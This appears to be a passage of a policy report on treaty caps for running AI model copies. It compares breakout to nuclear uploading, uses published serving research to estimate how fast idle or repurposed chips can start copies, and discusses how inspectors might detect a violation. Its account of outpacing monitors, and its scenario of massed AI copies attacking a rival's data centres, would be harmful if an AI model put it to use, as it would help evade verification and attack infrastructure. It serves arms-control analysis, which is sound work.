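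Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling relied too much on the idea that a handful of nuclear weapons can rule the world. If a few bombs cannot force a large country to surrender, a short lead in rearming is worth less, so a race to rearm is less tempting and disarmament is more stable than Schelling feared.

Uploading passes Schelling's test much more easily than rearming from zero. In 2012 the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence concluded that Russia would gain no militarily significant advantage by deploying far more warheads than New START allowed, including in a "cheating or breakout scenario". Some American submarines are always at sea, where Russia cannot reliably find them, and they could retaliate however many warheads Russia had added. Korda judged in 2023 that this was still true.

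A fairly high cap can tolerate a shorter breakout time than a low one, because the permitted weapons already protect each side against the other's head start. If two countries each have 1,550 warheads and one adds 480, it has about 1.3 times as many as its rival. A country that deploys ten warheads when both start at zero has a rival with none.

The United States had more room for uploading than Russia. In one exchange of treaty data, the United States had 660 deployed launchers and Russia had 505, a gap that the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data* called unhealthy for long-term stability. The United States had also cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each, so it could add warheads in more places. The 2012 study covered only the American side, so it is good evidence that the United States could tolerate a Russian breakout but weaker evidence that Russia felt equally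 safe.

### Two rivals with spare chips

We can also apply Schelling's test to copies of an AI. Suppose two rival states each run 10,000 copies under a cap and own enough chips for 100,000. Suppose also, for illustration, that starting the other 90,000 takes ten hours at a steady rate. One state breaks the limit, and the other notices and does the same two hours later.

The violator is never more than 18,000 copies ahead. Its total gain is two hours of work by 90,000 copies, or 7,500 copy-days. If both states then use all their copies on a weapons project that takes a million copy-days, each needs a little over ten days, and the violator finishes about two hours before its rival. Unless those two hours are decisive, the violator gains almost nothing by ending the agreement, even though its breakout time was only ten hours.

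This depends on the rival noticing quickly. If the rival took two weeks to notice, the violator would have finished the project before the rival began. But the rival could start its own copies without waiting for sanctions or a Security Council vote.

The result changes if the second state owns chips for only 20,000 copies. The violator then ends up with five times as many copies and finishes the project in about ten days, while its rival needs about fifty. Better detection would not help much, because the weaker state lacks the chips to match the violator however quickly it reacts. The cap had kept the two states equal, so the stronger one has the most to gain by breaking the agreement, and its failure would hurt the weaker one most. The gap in copies is much larger than any gap that uploading stored warheads could produce, since a full upload would roughly double one side's deployed warheads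 without affecting the other side's submarines.

Even with equal numbers of chips, a state with a better model, or with software that fits more sessions onto each chip, would get more from its hardware.

### When a few hours could be decisive

The case for tolerating a short breakout time depends on a small lead staying small, and there is a serious argument that with AI it might not. An extra warhead on a missile does nothing until someone fires it, and a government that fires it can expect retaliation, whereas an extra copy of an AI can start work immediately. The violator could use its first two hours to break into the other state's data centres and disable the systems that start new copies. If the attack worked, the two-hour lead would become permanent. Schelling feared the nuclear version of this, in which the first country to rearm attacks its rivals' means of rearming.

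The rival would need some equivalent of submarines at sea. It might keep some chips disconnected from outside networks, with the model's weights already stored beside them, so that an attack over the internet could not reach its whole stock. It would also have 10,000 permitted copies to defend it from the start. The violator would take a large risk, since a failed attack would expose the violation and leave a hostile rival with most of its chips intact. The main uncertainty is whether two hours of massed hacking could disable a well-defended country's data centres, and the nuclear record provides no evidence on this.

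A second version of the argument is that the extra copies could work on improving AI, so that the lead keeps growing. This seems less convincing for a lead of hours. Even if such work doubled a state's capabilities every month, a two-hour lead would add only about 0.2 percent to them. This growth would matter much only over a lead of weeks, which would require either slow detection or unequal chips.

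Governments might also act on the belief that hours are decisive even if it is false. Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), describes the worst confrontation as one in which each side thinks it can win by moving first and will lose if it is slow. His example was 1914, when a country prepared for war by taking the same steps it would take to launch one. Starting thousands of AI copies to defend a power grid would look much the same from outside as starting them to attack someone else's.

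Slowing both sides down may not solve this. In 2009 Schelling objected to storing warheads away from their missiles, because an enemy could disable such a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the transport between them, and inspections of the storage sites would reveal where to aim. Moving spare chips to a monitored warehouse, as Iran did with its centrifuges, has the same weakness. A state that destroyed its rival's warehouse, or got its own chips back into their servers first, might be ahead by weeks instead of hours. Spreading the spare chips over many sites would reduce the danger but give inspectors more places to watch.

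## How fast a computing cluster can start more copies of a model

The example of two rival states assumed that starting 90,000 extra copies takes ten hours, but it would probably take much less time on chips that already have power and a fast network. Cloud companies want to start copies quickly because demand for a model is hard to predict. *BlitzScale* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a record of real traffic in which requests rose fivefold within two seconds. A company that starts copies slowly must keep customers waiting or keep expensive chips idle with the model already loaded. Researchers have therefore already published much of the engineering that anyone breaking a copy cap would need.

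### The steps in starting a copy

Huawei's cloud division runs a model-serving system, DeepServe, on a large cluster of its own Ascend AI chips. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepServe*, divide the start of a new copy into five steps:

1. **Assign chips.** The cluster manager finds free servers and sets up a basic software environment on them.
2. **Launch the serving software.** This is the program that takes in requests, runs the model and returns its output. It loads its code libraries, initialises the chips and connects them to each other.
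3. **Load the weights.** They move into the chips' memory from a disk, from the server's ordinary memory or from another running copy.
4. **Allocate working memory.** The software reserves the space that sessions will use and does a warm-up run.
5. **Accept requests.** The manager adds the new copy to the list of places it can send work.

Launching the serving software is the slowest step in Huawei's system, even after engineers cut the time by about 35 percent. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, found something similar on Nvidia hardware. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, took 20.3 seconds to start a model with 3 billion weights on one H100. Loading the weights took about one second, because they were already in the server's ordinary memory. Most of the remaining time went to work on the server's ordinary processor, such as importing code libraries.

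Start-up time depends heavily on the software version. Kabakibo and colleagues found that start-up time on the same chip varied by more than a factor of four across nine major releases of vLLM, and that one update halved it. A software update could therefore make an inspector's estimate of breakout time wrong, even if the owner changed no hardware.

With larger models, loading the weights becomes the main delay. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how long vLLM took to start a model with 30 billion weights. Launching processes took 26 seconds, loading the model took 58, and allocating memory and preparing the chips' calculations took 23. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 60 gigabytes, which storage running at 50 gigabytes per second could deliver in 1.2 seconds. Loading took much longer largely because vLLM reads the model's many blocks of weights one after another,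 in sizes that suit the model's structure better than they suit the disk.

A complete start took about 50 seconds for models below 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for those around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. Yuan and colleagues then rewrote parts of vLLM to read data in larger pieces and do several jobs at once. On their faster test cluster, the modified version started models 3.2 to 7.2 times faster than standard serving software.

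An operator can do much of this work before deciding to break a limit. Huawei keeps a small pool of servers that already run the serving software but have no model loaded. It also predicts which models customers will want and copies their weights into the servers' ordinary memory. Each server has 1.5 terabytes of that memory, enough for a model with one trillion weights at one byte each. A firm could prepare all its spare servers this way and still comply with a cap of 10,000 loaded copies, because the weights would not yet be in the chips' memory.

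Spare chips that are running a different model also need little preparation. The new model's software can start while the old model is still answering requests, so only loading the new model has to wait for free chip memory. Yuan and colleagues found that this overlap, together with their faster loading, shortened the interruption by a factor of 4.6 to 11.8 compared with standard software.

### How copies multiply

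Consider the model with one trillion weights again. It fills 1,000 gigabytes, and a connection of 50 gigabytes per second can load it in 20 seconds. Once a second copy has the weights, both copies can pass them on, and the number doubles every round:

time per round = 1,000 GB ÷ 50 GB/s = 20 seconds

copies after n rounds = 2ⁿ

Ten rounds give 1,024 copies in 200 seconds, ignoring overheads. The firm in the opening case starts with 10,000 loaded copies instead of one, so it would pass 100,000 by the end of the fourth round, after 80 seconds.

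Almost all of this speed comes from letting the copies pass the weights to one another. If each new copy had to read the file in turn from a single store that delivers 50 gigabytes per second, starting 1,023 copies would take 5.7 hours, and starting 90,000 would take three weeks.

A cluster can copy a model even faster than by doubling if each server forwards the first piece of the file while it is still receiving the rest. Zhang and colleagues arrange servers in a chain that works this way. Suppose the operator cuts the trillion-weight model into 1,000 pieces, each of which takes 0.02 seconds to send. The first new copy is complete after 20 seconds. Each further link in the chain adds only the time needed to send one piece, so the last of 1,023 copies is complete about 20 seconds after the first. *λScale* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a "binomial pipeline", in which servers exchange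 different pieces at the same time. In the ideal case, this would deliver all 1,023 copies in just over 20 seconds.

The example also assumes a modest connection speed. A single 400-gigabit network link carries fifty gigabytes per second, and *fabric-lib (2025)* describes a cluster of H100s with one such link for every chip. In such a cluster, a copy spread over 16 chips could receive its weights in little more than a second if every link ran at full speed.

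These calculations assume that nothing else is using the network, but the copies that supply the weights may also be serving customers. When Zhang and colleagues chose the supplying copy carelessly, sending the weights took 1.5 times as long, and the longest pauses in the model's output grew by half. They avoided most of this by sending weights in the opposite direction to the customer traffic. A violator might accept worse service for a few minutes. Links between distant groups of servers can also be slower than links within a group, but each group needs to receive the weights from outside only once.

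All the servers can launch their software at the same time, so if start-up takes 300 seconds, it adds at most 300 seconds to the total. It would add much more only if the operator waited for each new copy to finish starting before using it to supply others. Ten rounds of 300 seconds would take 50 minutes. Copies starting on the same server slow each other down by competing for its processor and memory, but a trillion-weight copy occupies whole servers.

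Some machines will fail. If 2 percent of the new copies failed in every round, ten rounds would produce about 926 copies instead of 1,024. A chain is more fragile, since one failed server cuts off everything behind it until the operator routes around it. Hu and colleagues report that Huawei's system restarts a failed component within five minutes and sends that component's work elsewhere in the meantime.

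Memory is a harder limit. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip has 64 gigabytes, so two servers with eight chips each hold 1,024 gigabytes. The trillion-weight model would fit with only 24 gigabytes to spare for all its sessions, so an operator would probably need a third server. Software is also a limit, because λScale works only with models that fit on a single server and could not distribute this one across H100s without further development.

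### What researchers have measured

*ServerlessLLM (2024)* is an early system for starting models quickly, and most later researchers compare their systems with it. It loaded weights 3.6 to 8.2 times faster than PyTorch and Safetensors, two standard tools. *Enabling Efficient Serverless Inference Serving for LLM (Large Language Model) (2024)* describes ServerlessLLM's test hardware as a single server with eight chips and a cluster of four servers with four chips each. A more recent system, CAIRN, lets servers share the results of start-up work, so a server can quickly start even a model it has never run. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work (2026)* reports CAIRN's results for six small models.

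| Source | Hardware | Weights in the model | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 8 servers, each with one Nvidia H800 | 13 billion | Nvidia's standard communication library | Weights reached all 8 servers in under 1 second, up to 1.5 times faster |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 servers, each with eight Nvidia A800s | 24 billion | Loading from each server's own memory, about 2 seconds | Six copies in 1.2 seconds |
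| Yuan and colleagues | One cluster of eight Nvidia H20s | 30 to 671 billion | vLLM and SGLang, another serving program | Complete start 3.2 to 7.2 times faster |
| *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* | One server that had not run the model | Six small models | ServerlessLLM with vLLM, 57 to 85 seconds | Complete start in 11 to 21 seconds |

The one-second results mostly measure the time taken to move weights between servers whose software is already running. The results of 11 seconds or more include the time taken to launch at least part of the software. Zhang and colleagues argue that this difference can almost disappear, because they wrote their own serving software in faster programming languages and found that its start-up time was negligible.

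The largest speed-ups often reflect a slow baseline. *LLMs in Cloud (2026)*, a survey, reports that the FlashServe system started models up to 49 times faster than loading from Amazon's remote storage did, but only 3.3 times faster than another system, ServerlessLLM. Start-up time in seconds matters more for breakout time than these ratios do.

Most of these experiments also used far fewer chips than a large AI company has. Running 1,024 copies of the trillion-weight model on 16 chips each would take 16,384 chips, about 500 times as many as Zhang and colleagues had in their larger cluster. The experiments used models whose weights anyone can download, and most of those models are much smaller than a trillion weights. Starting copies on two thousand servers could also stall because of problems that hardly matter with four, such as bad network cables or every server requesting the same code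 library at once.

Some evidence comes from companies that run these systems commercially. Hu and colleagues write that DeepServe can start up to 64 copies in parallel within seconds. This requires servers with the software already launched, and the scaling test in their paper used a model with only 8 billion weights and went up to 32 copies. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report (2026)*, from an AI developer, describes management software that can start new model deployments "in seconds", but that is a tool description rather than a fleet-wide measurement.

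Larger fleets probably add minutes of delay, and perhaps an hour or two of repairs, without changing the basic calculation much. An operator can divide 16,384 chips into many small groups and start them all at once. Each group then resembles the clusters in these experiments, with one extra step to deliver the file.

### Moving chips from training to inference

When a developer decides to break a copy cap, many of its chips may be training new models. Training and inference can use the same chips, so nobody has to move equipment. The operator has to stop the training job, clear the chips' memory, launch the serving software and load the weights.

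The best evidence on how quickly weights can move between training chips and inference chips comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the trainer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Developers often train the model on one group of chips and run it on another, so they have to send the new weights from the first group to the second after every few adjustments.

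*fabric-lib* reports copying Kimi K2, a model with one trillion weights, from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in 1.2 seconds. Earlier systems took between 10 and 100 seconds for models of similar size. The new system is faster because every training chip sends its part of the weights directly to the inference chips that need it. The older systems first gathered all the weights on one chip, and that chip's network link became a bottleneck.

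Weights have to be rearranged when they move from training chips to inference chips, because training software splits a model across chips differently from serving software and often stores each weight with more precision. *WeightBridge (2026)* explains that the transfer software first has to work out which weights each training chip holds and which ones each inference chip needs. Preparing and loading the weights can take longer than sending them. In *FlashNext-RL (2026)*, the network needed only about 0.7 seconds to send 260 gigabytes to each receiving server, but a full update of 24 inference chips took 15 to 18 seconds, most of it spent gathering, converting and loading the weights.

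A firm can start more copies of a model it already serves without converting the weights, because it has a file in the right format. It would need to convert the weights only for a model fresh from training.

These transfers all go to inference chips that are already running their software, so the transfer times don't include converting a training chip to inference. *RLBoost (2025)* comes a little closer to that case. It adds borrowed chips to a training run whenever they become available. Each new machine fetches the latest weights, then starts work immediately without holding up the others. A machine on a slow connection takes longer to join.

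Saving the interrupted training run would add a few minutes. If the training software stores 14 bytes for every weight, mostly to track recent adjustments, a trillion-weight model has 14 terabytes to save, which takes 280 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second. Developers save their progress regularly, so a firm in a hurry could skip this step and lose only the work done since the last save.

The site's external network connection is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, even if the firm built the site only for training. A million sessions each producing 100 words a second would generate about 600 megabytes of text per second, roughly one percent of what a 400-gigabit link can carry. Agents that download large files or control other computers would need more bandwidth.

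The slower part is probably organisational. Staff have to take the chips away from the training team, change the software that assigns work to them, and fix servers that don't run the serving software properly. A company that does this routinely has already solved most of these problems. Huawei runs both serving and post-training, the further training of a finished base model, on the same cluster, and it designed DeepServe partly so that the two could share chips. A practised operator could plausibly convert a large cluster in half an hour to several hours. A team doing it for the first time might need a day or more, mostly to find and repair faults.

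### Is "within hours" right?

A reasonable range for starting about a thousand copies of a trillion-weight model is five minutes to six hours, if the chips have power, a fast network and no training job to interrupt. The low end assumes an ordinary software start of 300 seconds, with the weights spreading while the software launches. If the operator waits until the software is ready and then spreads the weights by simple doubling, the total is 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. Restarting failed components might raise the total to 15 minutes. The high end assumes that every copy reads the file in turn from one shared store, a mistake that a competent operator would avoid.

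A firm that already had the software running on its spare servers could start more copies in under a minute or two, which is faster than the low end of the range. It would need to prepare in advance, but this preparation is ordinary commercial practice and wouldn't look suspicious.

How fast an operator can start more copies depends more on its experience than on the number of copies. Going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 means starting many more at once, but each of the 10,000 already running can send the weights to new ones. A firm at a 10,000-copy cap also already runs serving software at that scale and replaces broken copies every day. A group that had stolen the weights and never served a large model could take days to get its first thousand copies working.

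If the spare chips are at another site, sending the model there can add a few hours. Yu and colleagues calculate that a 140-gigabyte model takes over 18 minutes to cross a connection of one gigabit per second. The trillion-weight model would take more than two hours. But the firm could send the file to every site months in advance without breaking the limit.

"Within hours" is therefore a safe estimate of the time needed, and an experienced operator would probably need less. In the example of the two rival states, the violator's lead stopped at 18,000 copies because its rival noticed two hours into a ten-hour start. If starting the copies takes 15 minutes instead, all 90,000 extra copies are running long before the rival notices. The violator's total gain in work is the same as before if the rival can start its own copies equally fast. But the violator could launch a cyberattack with 100,000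 copies against the rival's 10,000, and it would keep that advantage for more than an hour and a half.

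## How many more copies the available chips could run

A firm that can start copies in minutes will still eventually run out of chips. The size of a breakout therefore depends on how many chips the firm can free and how many each copy needs.

### Counting copies from chips

A stock of chips can run this many sessions:

sessions = (chips available ÷ chips per loaded copy) × sessions per loaded copy

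A firm with one million H100-equivalents is a realistic example of a leading developer. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a unit that lets analysts add up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and OpenAI about 1.74 million. These figures are rough, and OpenAI's could plausibly be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

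Suppose all the firm's chips are actual H100s and the firm uses a tenth of them for permitted copies of the trillion-weight model. Each copy needs 16 chips and can serve 28 sessions that work with long documents.

permitted copies: 100,000 ÷ 16 × 28 = 175,000 sessions

all chips: 1,000,000 ÷ 16 × 28 = 1,750,000 sessions

The firm goes from 6,250 loaded copies to 62,500. As long as the model stays the same, the chips per copy and the sessions per copy cancel out, and the increase depends only on the chips:

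multiplication factor = usable chips ÷ chips now running permitted copies

Here the available chips could run more copies by a factor of ten. An inspector could calculate this factor without knowing the model's size or how the serving software works, both of which a firm would want to keep secret.

The factor depends heavily on where negotiators set the cap. A firm that uses half its chips for permitted copies can at most double the number of copies it runs. If a new agreement cuts its permitted copies by four-fifths but lets it keep the chips, the factor rises from two to ten. A stricter cap therefore makes a proportionally larger breakout possible, unless the firm also gives up chips.

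If engineers halve the number of chips each copy needs, from 16 to eight, and each copy still serves 28 sessions, the million chips can run 125,000 loaded copies and 3.5 million sessions. Without buying any hardware, the firm can then run twenty times the original permitted number.

Engineers could store each weight in half a byte instead of a whole one, perhaps with some loss of quality. The gain would depend on how many chips they then used for each copy. The model would fill 500 gigabytes and fit on eight H100s, but only 140 gigabytes would remain for sessions, enough for 14 long ones. The firm would have twice as many loaded copies but the same number of sessions as before. It would do better to keep each copy on 16 chips, where 780 gigabytes would be free for 78 sessions. Total sessions would rise to about 4.9 million, though each would probably run more slowly. Under a cap on loaded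 copies, the first arrangement would count as a doubling and the second as no change.

### Which chips could join, and how soon

Schelling's idea of describing nuclear potential with a schedule also works for spare chips. The table divides the example firm's million chips into groups and adds a second site the firm has not yet built. The chip counts are invented, but the delays are realistic.

| Group of chips | Chips | Delay | Loaded copies so far | Multiple of permitted number |
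|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running permitted copies | 100,000 | none | 6,250 | 1 |
| Powered and idle | 50,000 | minutes | 9,375 | 1.5 |
| Busy with training or other customers | 750,000 | half an hour to a day or more | 56,250 | 9 |
| Installed without power | 50,000 | hours to months | 59,375 | 9.5 |
| In storage | 50,000 | weeks to three months | 62,500 | 10 |
| Second site, not yet built | 1,000,000 | about a year | 125,000 | 20 |

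**Powered and idle chips** are the quickest to use, but there are probably few of them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing. In its example disclosure, which uses illustrative figures, 7 percent is idle. That includes spare machines ready to replace failed ones, but also machines that are down and new racks not yet in use, so only part of the 7 percent could start copies within minutes.

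Market conditions in 2026 also suggest that few working chips are idle. A May analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Chip rental prices have risen about 30 percent this year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An owner that had built data centres ahead of demand, or in places few customers wanted, could still have many more idle chips. Inspectors would have to check each site, because a tight global market doesn't rule out idle chips in one country.

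Figures for chip utilisation can make the idle reserve look larger than it is, because a chip running at 10 percent of its peak arithmetic speed is not free 90 percent of the time. When a model writes text, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights and session data from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, Epoch AI assumes that chips serving a model achieve 5 to 30 percent of their peak arithmetic speed. For training, it assumes 15 to 35 percent in the main phase and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

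An operator can use some of that slack by adding sessions to copies that are already loaded, if those copies have enough free memory. This would be the fastest way to exceed a cap on sessions, because the operator would not have to start any new copies.

A violator could run more copies by taking chips that are busy with other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and gave research the larger share in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), most of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and training. If every chip serving OpenAI's customers in 2025 had been running permitted copies, the company could have roughly doubled the number of copies by stopping its research and using those chips too. In Dean and Larsen's example, serving customers takes 21 percent of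 the chips, including the 2 percent whose output the company later trains on. If a violator was running permitted copies on that 21 percent and switched all its other chips to running copies, it would have nearly five times as many.

Stopping research may be less disruptive than it sounds, because a firm can rerun interrupted experiments later. Epoch AI finds that the final training runs of finished models use only a minority of research computing, and that at OpenAI most of the rest went to experiments.

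A firm can also rent chips that another firm is already using. This year xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, and the deal required no new construction. A cap on each firm's copies would need a rule for such rentals, because a violator could otherwise rent many more chips.

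Renting also gives a developer less control over the chips it uses. Cloud companies own almost all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and they could cut off a firm that broke an agreement. They also run some copies themselves. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of Anthropic's computing in 2025 served Claude through cloud partners' own products, and it warns that a developer may be unable to redirect such chips to other work.

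A government could draw on more chips than any one firm. The five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Many of the other chips ran smaller companies' models, or systems that choose which adverts and posts people see. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta split its chips about evenly between its most advanced AI work and these recommendation systems. A state that broke an agreement could order its companies to hand over such chips, if it was willing to interrupt the services running on them.

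**Installed without power, or in storage.** Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. That leaves four to eight million sold but not yet in use. Some of these had probably not reached a data centre, since Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer. The estimate assumes a delay of three to six months between sale and use, and it does not separate chips that lacked electricity from chips in storage.

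Crated chips can be put to use quickly if a hall with power and cooling is ready. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

How soon chips without electricity could run copies depends on why they have no power. If the owner has switched them off to comply with an agreement, staff can switch them on again the same day. If their site is waiting for a grid connection, the delay could be many months, but the owner might be able to use another site's electricity. According to Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to equal about 1,210 H100s. An owner who replaced a site's H100s with stored GB200s could therefore get about 75 percent more computing capacity from the same power supply. This would take at least weeks, because staff would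 have to install new servers and probably new cooling.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites two Epoch AI figures for how long new data centres take to build. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. A gigawatt can power roughly a million H100-equivalents. If a hardware cap had left the example firm with only the 100,000 chips that run its permitted copies, it would need most of another gigawatt to reach a million.

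Finke uses the four-month figure to suggest how much notice a country should give before leaving an agreement. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement already has the chips and is starting to build. A violator without chips would take longer because it would also have to buy them. Both times are the fastest on record or on paper, so most builders would be slower. Finke adds that the times could be shorter if smaller data centres were enough.

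OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, which is exceptionally fast. A firm with no spare chips that bought new ones at that rate would need about 20 months to have ten times as many. By comparison, the firm in the table reaches nine times its permitted number of copies in about a day.

### The cost of keeping chips in reserve

A company would be unlikely to leave 900,000 chips idle just so that it could later exceed the limit on copies. Computing is the largest expense of a leading AI company. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip per hour, close to Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, 900,000 idle chips would cost about $16 billion a year.

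I think this objection is right about idle chips, but it doesn't apply to the larger reserve of chips that are already training models or serving other customers. Those chips pay for themselves until the firm decides to break the limit. Taking over the same 900,000 chips for a ten-day project would use about $430 million worth of computing. The true cost would be higher, since customers might leave and research would fall behind, but it would still be far less than the cost of keeping the chips idle for a year.

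Governments might also keep idle chips despite the expense, just as the United States and Russia kept their stored warheads under New START.

An agreement that limited training as well as copies could itself create an idle reserve. A firm would have no permitted use for its surplus chips, and might switch them off and wait for the agreement to end. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI research without wasting chips, so they would move computing from research to customers. In their example of a slowdown, research that makes AI more capable falls from 66 to 20 percent of all computing, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. That would leave far more copies running than before. To both slow research and reduce the number of copies, an agreement would probably have to reduce the number of chips.

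### Thirty thousand agents at one company

Few companies have published how many copies or sessions they run. Anthropic did so in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it uses AI in its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

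This is a count of agents, which are closer to sessions than to loaded copies, so it is a poor guide to how much hardware they use. If each agent were one long session of the trillion-weight model, 30,000 of them would need about 1,070 loaded copies on 17,000 H100s, or 1.4 percent of Anthropic's estimated stock at the end of 2025. With short sessions, they would need only 3,400 chips. If each agent had its own loaded copy for maximum speed, they would need 480,000 chips, or 40 percent of the stock. Anthropic's models may also be much larger or smaller than the one in this example.

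The figure leaves out agents on the company's other internal platforms and all agents that work for customers. It is also unclear whether an agent that starts several helpers counts once or several times.

An agent may not keep its share of a chip busy, either. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. The agents presumably spent some of that time waiting for tests or other programs to finish, and the same chips could have served other agents during those waits.

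Even so, the 30,000 agents give some idea of how large a breakout could be. If all 1.19 million of Anthropic's H100-equivalents ran long sessions of the example model, they could support about two million agents, nearly 70 times as many.

Epoch AI has instead tried to measure chips in terms of human work. It estimated that OpenAI was using 480,000 H100-equivalents, or 44 percent of its stock at the time, to run models. It concluded that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on the number of calculations these chips could do and the number of messages ChatGPT sent. A token is a word or part of a word. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so GPT-5's daily output would match that of 80 million workers.

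That comparison assumes that one of the model's tokens is worth one of a person's. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which reduces the total to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated seven million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that AI can already do.

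If OpenAI had moved its remaining chips to the same work, the seven million workers would have become about 16 million. That factor of 2.3 is much more certain than either number of workers, so a limit in an agreement would be much easier to calculate as a ratio of chips than as an amount of work.

### More copies without more chips

Efficiency gains create problems for both kinds of cap. Suppose again that engineers halve the number of chips each copy needs without losing any sessions. Under a cap of 6,250 loaded copies, the firm then needs only 50,000 chips to run them all, which leaves 950,000 spare and raises its multiplication factor from ten to twenty. Under a hardware cap of 100,000 chips, the factor does not matter, but the firm can run 12,500 copies without exceeding the cap.

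Some of these gains come from better chips, and how much better chips loosen a hardware cap depends on what the cap measures. A cap on the number of chips is the loosest, because one GB200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. A cap on electricity is somewhat tighter. OpenAI had about 515 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2023 and about 920 at the end of 2025, so a fixed power limit would have let its computing grow by nearly 80 percent in two years.

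A cap in H100-equivalents deals with both problems but leaves out memory. Epoch AI's version of the unit compares chips only by how many 8-bit calculations they can do per second. By this measure Nvidia's H200 equals one H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Sixteen H200s could hold the trillion-weight model and 125 long sessions, compared with 28 on sixteen H100s. Both sets of chips have the same arithmetic power, so the work done would rise less than the number of sessions. But a firm could get more out of its allowance by choosing chips with more memory, so an agreement would need to measure both memory and arithmetic power.

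Better software is harder to plan for, because no one can measure in advance how quickly it will reduce the computing that a given ability needs. Even a moderate rate of improvement would undermine a fixed cap within a few years. If the requirement halves every year, then after three years and four months 100,000 chips can do what a million could at the start. If it halves every six months, this takes 20 months, the same time a firm with 100,000 chips would need to buy enough to reach a million at OpenAI's recent rate of growth.

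AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, makes the most dramatic projection. It predicts that software will improve so much by the end of 2027 that a leading company could run a million copies of a superhuman AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 percent of its computing power. The forecast depends on many assumptions. If it were right, using all the company's chips could in principle raise the number of copies to nearly 17 million.

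The company in the scenario has a reason not to do that. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the company gives 35 percent of its computing to experiments. A violator that wanted faster AI research could not use all its chips to run copies, so the multiplication factor overstates what it would gain. The factor is a better guide for hacking or for designing a weapon on paper, where the copies need fewer chips beyond the ones they run on.

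As sessions need less computing and memory, more actors can break a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this does little harm to controls on chips already being monitored, because inspectors watch each chip individually, but that it does more harm to the search for hidden chips. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. With the example model, 10,000 H100s can run 17,500 long sessions today. If each session needed a tenth of the computing and memory, a site that size could run 175,000, as many as the example firm's entire permitted stock ran at the start.

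Negotiators could lower a hardware cap every year to keep pace, but each reduction would turn chips that owners had been using legally into spare ones. Unless the owners destroyed those chips or handed them over, the reductions would add to the reserve that makes a quick breakout possible.

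## Whether others could respond in time

Within minutes, an experienced operator could multiply the number of AI copies it runs, and leading developers already have enough chips to run several times the number a strict cap might allow. Whether a cap can still work depends on how quickly others can find out and respond.

### Breakout time in the AI debate

Before anyone had modelled the problem in detail, people worried that AI agreements might collapse too fast to save. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner dismissed hopes for a treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He thought any such treaty would be extremely unstable if the race was close, because "breakout" was too easy. Each side would fear that the other was about to let its AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and a side that fell months behind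 might never catch up.

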